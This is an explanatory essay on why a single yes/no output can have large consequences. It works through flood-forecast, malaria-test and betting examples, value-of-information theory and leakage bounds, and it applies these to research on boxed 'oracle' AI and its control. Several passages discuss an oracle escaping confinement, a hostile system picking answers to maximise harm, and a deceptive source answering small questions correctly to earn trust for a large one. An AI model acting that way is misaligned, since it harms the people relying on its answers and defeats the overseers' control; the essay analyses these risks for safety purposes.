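# How a single output bit can have large consequences

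## What an output bit is and how its effect is measured

An output bit is one binary answer, yes or no, that a system passes to whoever or whatever acts on it. It is the shortest possible answer, but it can still change a great deal because its effect depends on the decision it is used to make. The subject draws on information theory, decision theory and physics. It came up in research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, where several researchers proposed making a very capable system safe by only letting it answer questions, and later by shortening the answers.

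Every evening, a forecasting system outputs one symbol, yes or no, to predict whether a river will rise over its embankment before morning. Tonight it outputs yes. The coach of a rowing club uses that answer to decide whether to cancel the dawn session and carry the boats uphill. The director of a hospital on the flood plain uses the same answer to decide whether to move the patients out. If the answer is wrong and they both act on it, the club misses a morning's training, but patients may die in an unnecessary transfer.

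### The bit as a symbol and as a unit

The word "bit" has two uses, and most of the confusion about short answers comes from this. In one use, it means a binary symbol, a 0 or a 1. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the word from J. W. Tukey as a contraction of "binary digit" and noted that any device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. A group of N relays has 2^N joint positions, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N, so the group stores N bits.

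In the other use the bit is a unit of information. For someone who has to build a telephone line, a message is one selection from a set of possible messages, and the line must cope with whichever one comes. Messages usually mean something, but Shannon set their meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. What remains is probability. A symbol that had probability p of turning up carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the average surprise over a yes/no answer is its entropy:

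H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One output bit carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and usually less. H reaches this maximum when yes and no are equally likely, and falls to zero when the answer is certain in advance. Suppose both readers of the flood forecast expected a yes with probability 0.2. Then the yes carries about 2.3 bits of surprise, a no would have carried about 0.3, and the average weighted by probability is 0.72 bits.

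This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer concerns boats or patients, so the coach and the director get the same 2.3 bits. If the system answered yes on only one night in a thousand, its nightly answer would carry about a hundredth of a bit on average, but the hospital might still depend on it. Each toss of a fair coin to decide who sits in which seat of the boat carries a full bit.

In the standard illustration, from Weaver's (1949) *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a sender chooses between two messages, the complete King James Bible, coded as 0, and the word "Yes", coded as 1. A single relay, open or closed, can pick between them, so the information is one unit however long the two texts are. Weaver also sorted the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the meaning, and how effectively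 the meaning changes the receiver's conduct. Shannon's theory applies in the first instance to the accuracy of the symbols. Weaver thought that the levels overlap more than they seem to, since a receiver can only respond to differences that the channel gets across. This limits how many different responses a message can produce, but not how much any one of them matters.

### From output to outcome

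Measuring the effect of an output requires following it past the channel to its outcome. The system sends the output, a receiver takes some action or doesn't, and a better or worse outcome follows. The receiver need not be a person. Weaver was willing to count tracking equipment affecting a guided missile as communication, and in that case no person judges the signal before the missile acts on it.

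Two quantities describe this chain. The pass-through probability q is how much the answer changes the chance of the action:

q = P(action if 1) − P(action if 0)

The stakes S are the difference that the action makes:

S = expected value with the action − expected value without it

The expected impact of sending 1 instead of 0 is then q × S. The action has probability a₁ after a 1 and a₀ after a 0, and the expected value is V with the action and W without it. Sending 1 therefore has expected value a₁V + (1 − a₁)W, sending 0 has expected value a₀V + (1 − a₀)W, and the difference is (a₁ − a₀)(V − W).

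In this invented example, the chance of a flood tonight is 0.5 given all the evidence, including the forecast. Moving the hospital's patients would save 40 lives in a flood, but the move would kill 2 patients whether or not there is a flood, because some are too ill to travel safely. So S = 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 18 lives. The director would evacuate with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.1 after a no, so q = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the expected impact is 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 lives. For the coach, moving the boats saves £300 of damage in a flood and costs £50 of lost training either way, so S = 0.5 × £300 − £50 = £100. If the coach trusts the system as much as the director does, the same yes has an expected impact of 0.8 × £100 = £80.

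The output symbol doesn't affect the river, so the chance of a flood is one half whether the answer is yes or no. If that chance were 2 percent, the stakes for the hospital would be 0.02 × 40 − 2 = −1.2 lives, meaning a yes would lead to 1.2 more deaths than a no, on average. The formula gives the size and direction of an answer's effect, and a wrong answer can have as large an effect as a right one.

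Neither factor includes the length of the message. S depends on the hospital, the patients and the water, while q depends on the director's trust and habits and on any rules that bind the decision. A forty-page report might persuade the director more firmly than a yes, but that could only raise q from 0.8 towards 1, and the impact from 14.4 lives to at most 18. A longer message can also describe a course of action the director had not thought of, but when the choice is between the same two actions, a single symbol can already have most of the effect.

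Measuring q requires taking one night and changing only the symbol. Comparing evacuations on nights when the system answered yes with those on nights when it answered no would be misleading, because on very wet nights the system tends to answer yes and the director, who can see the rain, tends to evacuate anyway. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, which proposes a rule for how a question-answering AI should report probabilities, likewise treats the report as an intervention and not as evidence of whatever produced it. A noisy line lowers q, so if one symbol in ten arrives flipped, the director's q falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The value of q can be negative if the receiver distrusts the source enough to do the opposite.

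The product q × S covers the simplest case, with one receiver and one action. When several people act on the same answer, their impacts add up if their decisions do not interact, but often they do. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Answering 0.1 discourages everyone and makes the chance of success 0.1, while answering 0.9 brings in money and effort and makes it 0.9. Either answer would be accurate once given, but the choice between them changes the chance of success by 0.8. Requiring accuracy therefore does not by itself keep an answer's impact small.

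### Compared with what?

"The effect of a yes" has no meaning until one states a baseline, the thing that the answer is compared with. So far the baseline has been the other answer. Suppose that the director would evacuate with probability 0.3 if the system sent nothing at all. The same yes then has three different effects:

| Baseline | Chance of evacuation under the baseline | Effect of a yes, in expected lives |
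|---|---|---|
| The other answer (no) | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| A fair coin flip in place of the answer | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| No answer | 0.3 | 10.8 |

A coin flip is the natural baseline for measuring what the system's choice of symbol adds to a channel that would carry some symbol anyway. Someone deciding whether to consult the system at all should compare its output with no answer. But silence isn't fully neutral, since a hospital that expects a forecast every evening may become alarmed if it gets none. Heitzig accounts for this by treating a refusal to answer as another output that produces its own reaction.

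All these figures are expected values. The realised effect, the difference the answer actually makes on the night, can be far larger or smaller.

### Where the question arose

Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions, according to the LessWrong entry *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It reviews methods of controlling an oracle, from physical confinement to the design of its motives, and cautiously concludes that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. But an oracle can still affect the world through its output channel, and *Oracle AI* warns that a very intelligent system could have a deep impact this way.

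In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed, among other designs, a "low-bandwidth Oracle" with restricted output, which at the extreme may only answer yes or no. They called it safe because they considered it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to the system's release from confinement.

Whether a short answer can free the AI is a separate question from whether it can have large consequences. Length clearly matters for the first question, because talking a guard into opening the door takes argument, promises or threats, and one symbol is too short to contain them. The answer to the second depends on q and S, and the hospital director's decision shows that both can be large when the message is a single symbol.

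The basic model that Armstrong and O'Rourke start from shows how an analysis can omit the second question. The oracle begins in a start state and picks an output. At least one output leads to escape, and the others lead to a state called "end". A town that made the right decision and a town that made a disastrous one are both in that end state. This is reasonable in a model built to study escape, but a proof of safety within it covers only escape. The two researchers knew that answers have other effects, and they simulated 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to published predictions. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6, so the answer raised its profit by 1.8 without any escape. They also warned against asking a low-bandwidth oracle any question where the answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, since the oracle would then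 be determining the outcome more than describing it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a method that limits an AI's effect on the world through every route except the content of its output. This confines the risk to the output, which they say "can still be very dangerous".

The current form of the idea relies on how the system is trained rather than on confining it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability of statements. It argues that such a system is very unlikely to acquire goals of its own because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The argument addresses hidden goals, but not harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. A flood forecaster of this kind could have no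 goals of its own, report its best estimate, and still be wrong on the night the hospital acts on it. The design does consider consequences at one point, just before an answer is given. A guardrail treats answering as an action and compares its predicted harm with a baseline of not answering. If answering would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a fixed threshold, the system withholds the answer. This comparison applies to replies of any length, including a single word.

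Driving q down to zero would make an oracle harmless but also useless, because its answers would never change anyone's chance of doing anything. Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle to be informed, and hence moved, by what it reports, so the influence is the purpose. Some questions, however, have low stakes. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work, mentions a system that might safely report whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory, and adds that nobody can see how to use this "to save the world". The expected impact of this one-bit output is small as long as no important decision depends on the theorem, and it would grow if one did.

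An output bit can gain leverage in four ways. It can settle a decision whose stakes are already high, as it does for the hospital director. It can select one of several prepared plans, which can be as long and detailed as needed because the receiver already has them. It can trigger the release of energy, money or commitments that somebody stored beforehand. Or it can disturb a system that is chaotic or close to a tipping point, where a very small push can grow into a large difference without anyone deciding that it should.

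## How the stakes of a decision set the value of one bit

The value of a message depends on how much better the receiver can do with it than without it. In the flood example, sending the hospital director a yes instead of a no had an expected impact of 14.4 lives, but that isn't the forecast's value to the hospital, because without a forecast the director would still have to decide and might well decide correctly.

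Ronald Howard made this comparison the basis of *Information Value Theory* (1966), an early paper in decision analysis. The theory gives a message a value in money, or in whatever unit the receiver cares about:

value of the message = best expected value with it − best expected value without it

The baseline is no answer, and in both terms the receiver knows how reliable the message is and picks the best action available.

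### One choice and one bit

Take a receiver who can either act or not act. Not acting leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Acting gains G if the state of the world is good and loses L if it is bad, and the receiver thinks the good state has probability p. ("Good" only means that acting pays. For the evacuation, awkwardly, the good state is the flood.) The stakes S are therefore G in the good state and −L in the bad one, and before any message arrives they average pG − (1 − p)L. The receiver acts if this average is above zero, so:

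value without the bit = max(0, pG − (1 − p)L)

Now a system sends one bit. It sends a 1 with probability h when the state is good (the hit rate) and with probability f when the state is bad (the false-positive rate). A receiver who acts on a 1 and holds back on a 0 gains G with probability ph and loses L with probability (1 − p)f. Ignoring the bit is still allowed, so the receiver gets the best of three policies:

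value with the bit = max(0, pG − (1 − p)L, phG − (1 − p)fL)

A fourth policy, acting on a 0, helps only if h is smaller than f, and the formulas here assume it isn't. The value of the bit is the difference between the two lines, and it takes one of two forms:

- for a receiver who would otherwise not act, phG − (1 − p)fL
- for a receiver who would otherwise act, (1 − p)(1 − f)L − p(1 − h)G

If the expression is negative, the receiver should ignore the bit, which is then worth nothing. The upper expression is the value of the opportunities the bit opens up, minus the harm from false alarms. The lower expression is the harm from the mistakes the bit prevents, minus the value of the opportunities it makes the receiver miss.

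Every term contains either G or L once, so multiplying both by c multiplies the value by c, while p, h and f stay the same and the message is still one bit with the same entropy. For problems with many actions and states, Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proved that multiplying all payoffs by k makes information at least as valuable as before, for any information and any prior belief, if and only if k is at least 1. A message's length does limit some other quantities, such as how much a tip can add to the growth rate of a bettor's capital.

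The simplest case has p = 0.5, G = L and a bit that is always right. Without the bit, acting and not acting both have an expected value of zero. With it, the receiver gains G half the time and loses nothing the rest of the time, so the bit is worth G/2. That is $5 if the choice can win or lose $10, and $5 billion if it can win or lose $10 billion.

Most decisions are less evenly balanced than this. In general, a perfect bit is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. For the hospital, G is 38 lives, the 40 saved in a flood minus the 2 patients who die in the move, and L is 2. If the chance of a flood before the forecast arrives is one half, a perfect forecast is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 life. The director should evacuate even without a forecast, so a perfect one only spares the 2 patients when there is no flood. The figure of 14.4 lives is much larger because it compares a yes with a no, and a no would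 usually lead this director to leave the patients in a building with an even chance of flooding.

### When a thousand pages are worth nothing

Suppose the director has already moved the patients when a consultant delivers a thousand-page study of the river. The study contains millions of bits, some of which may be surprising, but none of them can change the evacuation. For that decision, the two terms in Howard's subtraction are therefore equal, and the study is worth zero. A study that arrives in time is also worth zero if evacuation would still be the better choice whatever its findings.

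*Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, Washburn's essay on military operations research, gives an example in which the fact that carries more information is worth less. A commander is deciding whether to fire at a tank that is Red (hostile) with probability 0.9 and Blue (friendly) with probability 0.1. Learning the tank's colour would give the commander 0.469 bits, while learning whether its serial number is odd or even, which are equally likely, would give a full bit. If hitting a Blue tank loses as much as hitting a Red one gains, knowing the colour is worth a tenth of that amount and knowing the serial number is worth nothing.

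Washburn adds that the receiver must also have the power to use the information. A general quoted in the essay worried that soldiers with more information might "just die smarter". Habit can also keep a receiver from using information. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, cite earlier studies in which health workers kept treating patients for malaria after a negative test. For those workers, the pass-through probability q was close to zero, so the test had almost no value.

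A short message can be worth a lot to someone who will use it. Washburn describes Griggs, Parnell and Lehmkuhl's (1997) model of an air campaign, in which each plan's score is the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. The best achievable average score was 119.4 without a weather forecast and 139.7 with a forecast of good, marginal or bad weather, which takes at most 1.6 bits to send.

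### The action threshold

Setting pG equal to (1 − p)L gives the probability at which the receiver is indifferent between acting and not acting:

p* = L / (L + G)

The receiver should act if the probability is above p* and not if it is below. Doctors call p* the treatment threshold, an idea Bisoffi and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. In the flood example, the director's threshold is 2/40, or 5 percent. The coach gains £250 by moving the boats if there is a flood and loses £50 by moving them if there isn't, so the coach's threshold is 50/300, or about 17 percent.

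A bit is worth most to a receiver whose p is at the threshold. Further down, the good state is too unlikely for there to be many opportunities to catch, and further up, there are few mistakes left to prevent. At the threshold itself, the value is

(h − f) × GL / (G + L)

which is the accuracy of the bit multiplied by a measure of what depends on the choice. For a perfect forecast and the hospital, this is 38 × 2 / 40 = 1.9 lives. The table also shows a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time in either state (h = 0.9, f = 0.1).

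| Chance of a flood before the forecast | Value of a perfect forecast, in lives | Value of a 90 percent accurate forecast, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 (the threshold) | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the chance of a flood is one half, the forecast has zero value even though it is right nine times in ten. A forecast of no flood only lowers that chance to 10 percent, and the director should still evacuate at anything over 5 percent. The forecast can change a sensible director's decision only if the chance beforehand lies between about 0.6 and 32 percent.

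Bisoffi and colleagues worked out the same kind of range for a real yes/no test, the rapid malaria test, in Burkina Faso. They assumed that treatment kills 1 patient in 10,000, and estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7 percent of children under five and 0.14 percent of older patients. Counting only deaths, treatment is then better than no treatment when the chance of malaria is above 0.3 percent for young children or 7.1 percent for older patients. In the rainy season, a feverish child under five had a 63 percent chance of having malaria, and the test could change the right decision only if that chance were below 3.2 percent. So the nurse should treat the child without testing. An older patient had a 25 percent chance, which was within the range of 3 to 60.9 percent where the test was worth doing.

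The test is worthless for the young child, even though the child has far more at stake than the older patient. Large stakes make a bit valuable only if the receiver is close enough to indifference for the bit to change the choice. The bit must also be worth more than it costs to obtain. When Bisoffi and colleagues put a money value on treatment and on each death averted, the test was worth at most €0.64 for an older patient in the rainy season, less than its cost of €0.71.

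Imperfect information loses value faster than perfect information as a decision moves away from the threshold. In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) considered an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The well's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and a seismic survey would have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. If the company were indifferent about drilling, the survey would be worth half as much as perfect information. But the company already leans towards drilling, so the survey is worth only 21 percent as much as perfect information. That is about $0.84 million, less than the survey's $2 million price.

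### Why a little information can be worth exactly zero

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. An example with two actions shows why. Let G = L, so that the threshold is 0.5, and let the receiver start at p = 0.3. A report that is right 69 percent of the time in either state can raise p to at most 0.49. The receiver still doesn't act, so the report is worth nothing, even if G and L are $10 billion. At those stakes, a report with 80 percent accuracy would be worth $1 billion, and one with 100 percent accuracy would be worth $3 billion.

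*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the theorem's conditions. There must be finitely many states and signals, and the signal probabilities must change smoothly as information increases from zero. The receiver's best decision rule must also change continuously, starting from the same action for every signal. Near that starting point, a little more information moves some probability from one signal to another, but both signals still lead to almost the same action, so the gains and losses cancel. If a larger amount of information is worth something, its value must therefore grow at an increasing rate over some range. A buyer who pays a fixed price per unit will then buy either none or a substantial amount.

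The result can fail for a receiver who is exactly at the threshold, because both actions are then equally good and any report that beats chance has some value. It can also fail if a signal is rare but conclusive. For example, the same receiver might be at p = 0.3, with $10 billion to win or lose, and use a system that sends a yes only 1 percent of the time but is always right when it does. The system's answer carries less than 0.02 bits of information about the state, while the 69 percent accurate report carries 0.09. But the rare yes makes the receiver act, so the system is worth 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million.

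Whether a little information has any value depends partly on how "a little" is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far the receiver's beliefs move on average, and the drop in entropy is one possible scale for this. Even the first small amount has positive value if the sender picks the signal of that size that helps the decision most, but it is almost always worth nothing if the sender picks the least helpful one. This matters for a limit on output because a system that is free to choose what its one bit is about can choose something decisive.

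### Which decisions make information more valuable

Changes to a decision other than multiplying its payoffs can also make information worth more. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer looks for changes that do this for every kind of information and every prior belief. Such a change must leave the receiver at least as responsive to information, so that any two beliefs that used to lead to different actions still do, and it must make the receiver's choice of action matter more.

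Giving the receiver another option can raise or lower the value of information. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a doctor has a patient whose hand may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If the insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, information becomes at least as valuable as before. If the insurer instead covers gentle exercises, a safe compromise that helps a fracture somewhat, information can lose value. A doctor who thought a sprain and a break equally likely would have benefited from any evidence, but will now prescribe the exercises unless the evidence is fairly strong. Taking options away is worse, since removing one of only two useful actions makes all information worthless.

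De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, found that every kind of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate decision, made alongside it, with the two payoffs added together. Scaling up the payoffs fits this description, since doubling them is like facing the same choice twice. If a health ministry that uses the evening forecast to decide about one hospital used it for fifty similar hospitals on the same river, the forecast would be worth fifty times as much, even though it would still be one bit and each decision would be no bigger.

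### Where strict proportionality breaks down

The value of a bit grows in proportion to the payoffs only if the receiver is risk-neutral, meaning that winning $2 million is exactly twice as good as winning $1 million. Bickel's oil company would pay $3.96 million for perfect information about the well if it were risk-neutral, and $4.90 million if it had a risk tolerance of $100 million (a lower figure means a more cautious company). If the mean and standard deviation of the well's payoff were both ten times as large and the risk tolerance stayed at $100 million, Bickel's formula would put the value of the information at about $71 million, well over ten times as much. If they were a hundred times as large, the value would be about $112 million, only 23 times as much. A company this cautious cares very little about gains beyond a few hundred million dollars, so information that would secure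 them adds little value.

Greater risk aversion can either raise or lower the value of information, according to a proof by Hilton (1981) that Bickel cites, and Whitmeyer reaches a similar conclusion. Risk aversion can also make it ambiguous which of two bits is more valuable. Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, compare two departments of one organisation. One can accept or decline an even gamble to win or lose $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses $2,000. In each case, one bit would reveal the gamble's outcome. For risk tolerances between about $2,200 and $4,850, the first department's bit adds more expected utility, but the second department should pay more for its bit. Abbas and Hazen proved that these two measures are guaranteed to agree across different decisions only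 if the receiver is risk-neutral.

People also prepare more carefully for larger choices. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) proves that, in a symmetric choice between two actions, a decision maker who must spend resources to get information chooses correctly more often when the payoffs are larger. Someone facing a $10 billion choice will probably commission studies before asking for a yes or a no. If those studies have already made the receiver 90 percent sure which action is right, a perfect bit is worth $1 billion, instead of the $5 billion it would be worth at even odds. The bit's value is then less than proportional to the stakes, but still very large.

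### Following a wrong bit

In Howard's theory, a message can never have negative value, because the receiver can always ignore it. Washburn found this puzzling, since disinformation exists. Shannon's measure doesn't account for disinformation either, because on average a signal can't increase uncertainty. Both results assume that the receiver knows how the signal relates to the world. The bit can do harm when the receiver is wrong about that relationship and acts on the bit anyway.

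In the worst case, the bit is always wrong and the receiver trusts it completely. The receiver then acts only in the bad state and, compared with having no bit, loses the larger of pG and (1 − p)L. A bit that is always right gains the smaller of the two, so the loss is bigger than the gain unless the two amounts are equal. They are equal when p = 0.5 and G = L, where the loss and the gain are each $5 on the $10 choice and $5 billion on the $10 billion one. At an even chance of a flood, a perfect forecast saves the hospital 1 life on average compared with no forecast, and a reversed forecast that the director obeys loses 19.

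A bit can do harm even if its sender doesn't intend any. Suppose that the chance of a flood is even and the director obeys the 90 percent accurate forecast, when the right policy is to ignore it and evacuate. This mistake loses an average of 1 life a night. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, but a false no before a flood loses 38 lives. These losses grow in proportion to G and L, as does the value of a good bit.

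A rational receiver protects against this by discounting the source. Let t be the probability that the source is always right, and 1 − t the probability that it is always wrong. In the even case the bit is worth (2t − 1) × G/2, which falls to zero at t = 0.5. Below that, the receiver should do the opposite of what the bit recommends, so a source known to be always wrong is as useful as one known to be always right. The director has to be stricter, because at an even chance of a flood, staying put after a "no" makes sense only if t is above 0.95.

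The amount of trust that a receiver needs doesn't rise with the scale of the decision. If G and L both grow a thousandfold, the director still needs 0.95, but the loss from misplaced trust grows a thousandfold. In the even case, a source with a 1 percent chance of being always wrong carries an expected loss of 5 cents on the $10 choice and $50 million on the $10 billion one. Estimating t is also harder if the source is ill-meaning and can tell large questions from small ones. It could answer ten thousand $10 questions correctly without hurting its aims, and that record would tell the receiver very little about how it will answer the $10 billion question.

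## What a limit on output length does guarantee

A k-bit output can make an outcome at most 2^k times as likely as a random output of the same length would, so one bit can at most double a probability. A receiver can rely on this limit without trusting the source, however clever or hostile it is. This is the best reason for counting the bits that an untrustworthy AI system is allowed to send.

### The doubling bound

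The proof is short. Take any outcome E. Let x stand for the whole situation, including everything the system knows, and let P(E | x, y) be the chance of E when the receiver gets output y in that situation. A k-bit output has 2^k possible values. If a random process picks among them with equal probability, the chance of E is their average:

random chance of E = (1 / 2^k) × (sum of P(E | x, y) over all 2^k outputs y)

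If the system picks one output instead, the chance of E is a single term of that sum. No term is negative, so one term can't exceed the whole sum, and the whole sum is 2^k times the random chance. This is true in every situation x, so it is also true on average across situations. A system that mixes its outputs only gets an average of such terms, which is no better than the largest of them. Therefore:

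P(E under any rule) ≤ 2^k × P(E under a random output)

The proof doesn't mention how the system chooses, so it covers a broken thermostat and a superintelligence equally well.

Suppose the hospital director always obeys the evening forecast and the chance of a flood is one half. The outcome to avoid is a flood with the patients still in the building. If a coin flip replaced the forecast, this would happen with probability 0.25. A hostile system that knew whether the river would flood could answer no before every flood and double the probability to 0.5, the most the bound allows. Evacuation would have saved 40 lives in a flood, so the expected loss from leaving patients behind rises from 10 lives to 20. The same bound applies to expected harm, as long as the harm can't go below zero.

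Applying the bound to the probability of harm gives a minimum probability of safety. If a coin flip leaves everyone safe with probability 0.99, the probability of harm is 0.01. Choosing the bit deliberately can raise that to at most 0.02, so the probability of safety can't fall below 0.98. If a coin flip leaves everyone safe with probability 0.5, the minimum is zero.

| Chance of the outcome if the output is random | Highest chance with 1 chosen bit | Highest chance with 10 chosen bits | Highest chance with 30 chosen bits |
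|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 1 in a thousand | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bound in the top row is very reassuring. If a random yes or no has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a catastrophe, then a yes or no from even the most malicious system has at most a two-in-a-billion chance. In the bottom row, the bound rules out nothing. Both rows involve one bit and the same factor of two, and they differ only in how dangerous a random answer would be.

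The limit is reassuring only if the people relying on the answer would accept a coin flip in its place. They might for a question about an obscure theorem. But a hospital director would never flip a coin to decide whether to evacuate, which is roughly why the hospital pays for a forecast. People tend to consult an oracle about choices where a random answer isn't good enough, and the limit gives little protection for those choices.

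The guarantee compares the system's answer with a coin flip that the receiver believes is the system's answer, since a receiver who knew about the coin would ignore it. The k bits also have to include everything the receiver might react to. If the system can say yes, say no or stay silent, it has three outputs and the factor is 3. If it can give its yes or no at any minute of an hour, it has 120 outputs and the factor is 120. The factors for repeated answers multiply, so thirty nightly one-bit forecasts form a 30-bit output with a factor of about a billion, which can use up a one-in-a-billion margin.

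### Gains as ratios

Security researchers arrived at the same factor by considering the receiver, in their case an attacker trying to learn a secret, perhaps a password, from what a program reveals. Shannon's average can mislead here. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) recounts Geoffrey Smith's example of a program that reveals an entire secret, such as a cryptographic key, one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Seven eighths of the entropy remains on average, so the program looks fairly secure despite these leaks.

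Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore measured what the attacker can do with the output. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's gain from making guess w when the secret is x, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can reward an exact guess, a near miss, or a correct guess about one part of the secret. If the secret has value x with probability π(x), the best expected gain before any output is

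V = the maximum over guesses w of Σ π(x) g(w, x)

where the sum runs over all secrets x. After an output, the attacker updates the probabilities and makes the best guess for that output. Averaging the resulting gain over all the outputs gives V′. The g-leakage is log₂(V′/V), the number of doublings in the attacker's expected gain.

Subtracting V from V′ would give Howard's value of the message, but g-leakage divides them.

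The 2012 paper's main result has the name "Miracle Theorem". For every gain function and every set of prior probabilities, the g-leakage is no larger than a single number, the program's min-capacity, which depends only on how its outputs relate to the secret:

min-capacity = log₂ of the sum, over outputs y, of the largest P(y | x) for any secret x

To see why, let w be the attacker's best guess after output y. It contributes Σ π(x) P(y | x) g(w, x) to the average. Replacing each P(y | x) with its largest value over x can't lower this sum, because no gain is negative. The sum then equals that largest value times the expected gain of w before any output, and that expected gain is at most V. Summing over the outputs gives V′ ≤ V × (the sum of the largest values), and taking the logarithm of V′/V gives the theorem.

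If the secret fully determines the output, each largest value is 1 and the sum is the number of possible outputs, so a k-bit output can multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most 2^k. The factor is smaller for a noisy output. For example, a flood forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a flood is coming, has a sum of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A receiver whose gains are never negative can therefore use it to gain at most 80 percent more, on average, than the best they could expect without the forecast.

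The guarantee also applies when an attacker wants to learn a different secret and knows how it is related to the one the output is about, as when a flood warning also reveals which roads will close. Mestel gives an exact formula for the most that such an attacker can learn, and this amount never exceeds the min-capacity. Mestel's main result is about deterministic systems that have finitely many internal states and interact with their users over many rounds. The information that can get through such a system grows either in proportion to the number of rounds or only with its logarithm. Mestel regards the first case as dangerous and the second as safe. A nightly yes or no that can vary freely is in the dangerous class, because it can reveal 1,000 bits over 1,000 nights. An alarm that can ring only once, after which the system shuts down, has 1,001 possible histories over the same period, so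 it can reveal only about 10 bits.

### Why the difference matters more

The Miracle Theorem applies to every gain function because leakage is the ratio of V′ to V, which doesn't depend on the scale of the gains. If every gain is multiplied by a billion, V′ and V both grow a billionfold and the leakage stays the same. Two years after the first paper, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argued in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the difference V′ − V is sometimes more significant than the ratio. For example, if a system raises an attacker's chance of success from 2^−1000 to 2^−700, the ratio is 2^300, but the chance has risen by less than 2^−700 and the secret is still safe for any practical purpose.

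Another of their examples has 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks one user at random and reveals that user's name and password. For an attacker who needs the whole list of passwords, the chance of guessing it rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990. For an attacker who needs only one working password, the chance rises from 2^−10, about one in a thousand, to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2^10, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the absolute increase is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

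Alvim and colleagues point out that for any one attacker, with fixed gains and prior beliefs, ratios and differences always rank programs in the same order. The two measures can give different rankings when comparing different attackers or different uses of the same output. A length limit is therefore a good tool for comparing two channels that inform the same decision, but a poor one for comparing a coach's decision with a hospital's.

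A difference isn't always the better guide. The researchers note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are increases of 0.3. But when gains are measured in money, the difference is the expected profit from the attack, which an attacker would weigh against the attack's cost.

The ratio can fail as a measure when money can be lost as well as won. When a choice is equally likely to win or lose $10 billion, a perfect bit raises the best expected value from zero to $5 billion. No multiple of zero is $5 billion, so the Miracle Theorem doesn't apply. It does apply to the receiver's total wealth if the receiver starts with $10 billion, because that wealth can't fall below zero. Expected wealth then rises from $10 billion to $15 billion, a factor of 1.5, which is within the limit of 2. Someone who starts with $10 and faces the same choice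 over $10 also gets a factor of 1.5, but an expected gain of only $5.

### The gambler with a private wire

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who bets on a series of games between two evenly matched baseball teams. A private wire carries each result to the gambler, one bit per game, before the bookmakers hear of it, and the gambler can still bet at even money. The gambler bets everything each time, so each bit exactly doubles the money, and the amount won depends on the stake. After N games the fortune is 2^N times its original size.

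At these odds, a gambler who bets everything on one perfect tip doubles their money, so the winnings equal the stake. Turning $1 into just over $1 billion takes 30 tips, but a gambler who already has $1 billion can win another billion with a single tip.

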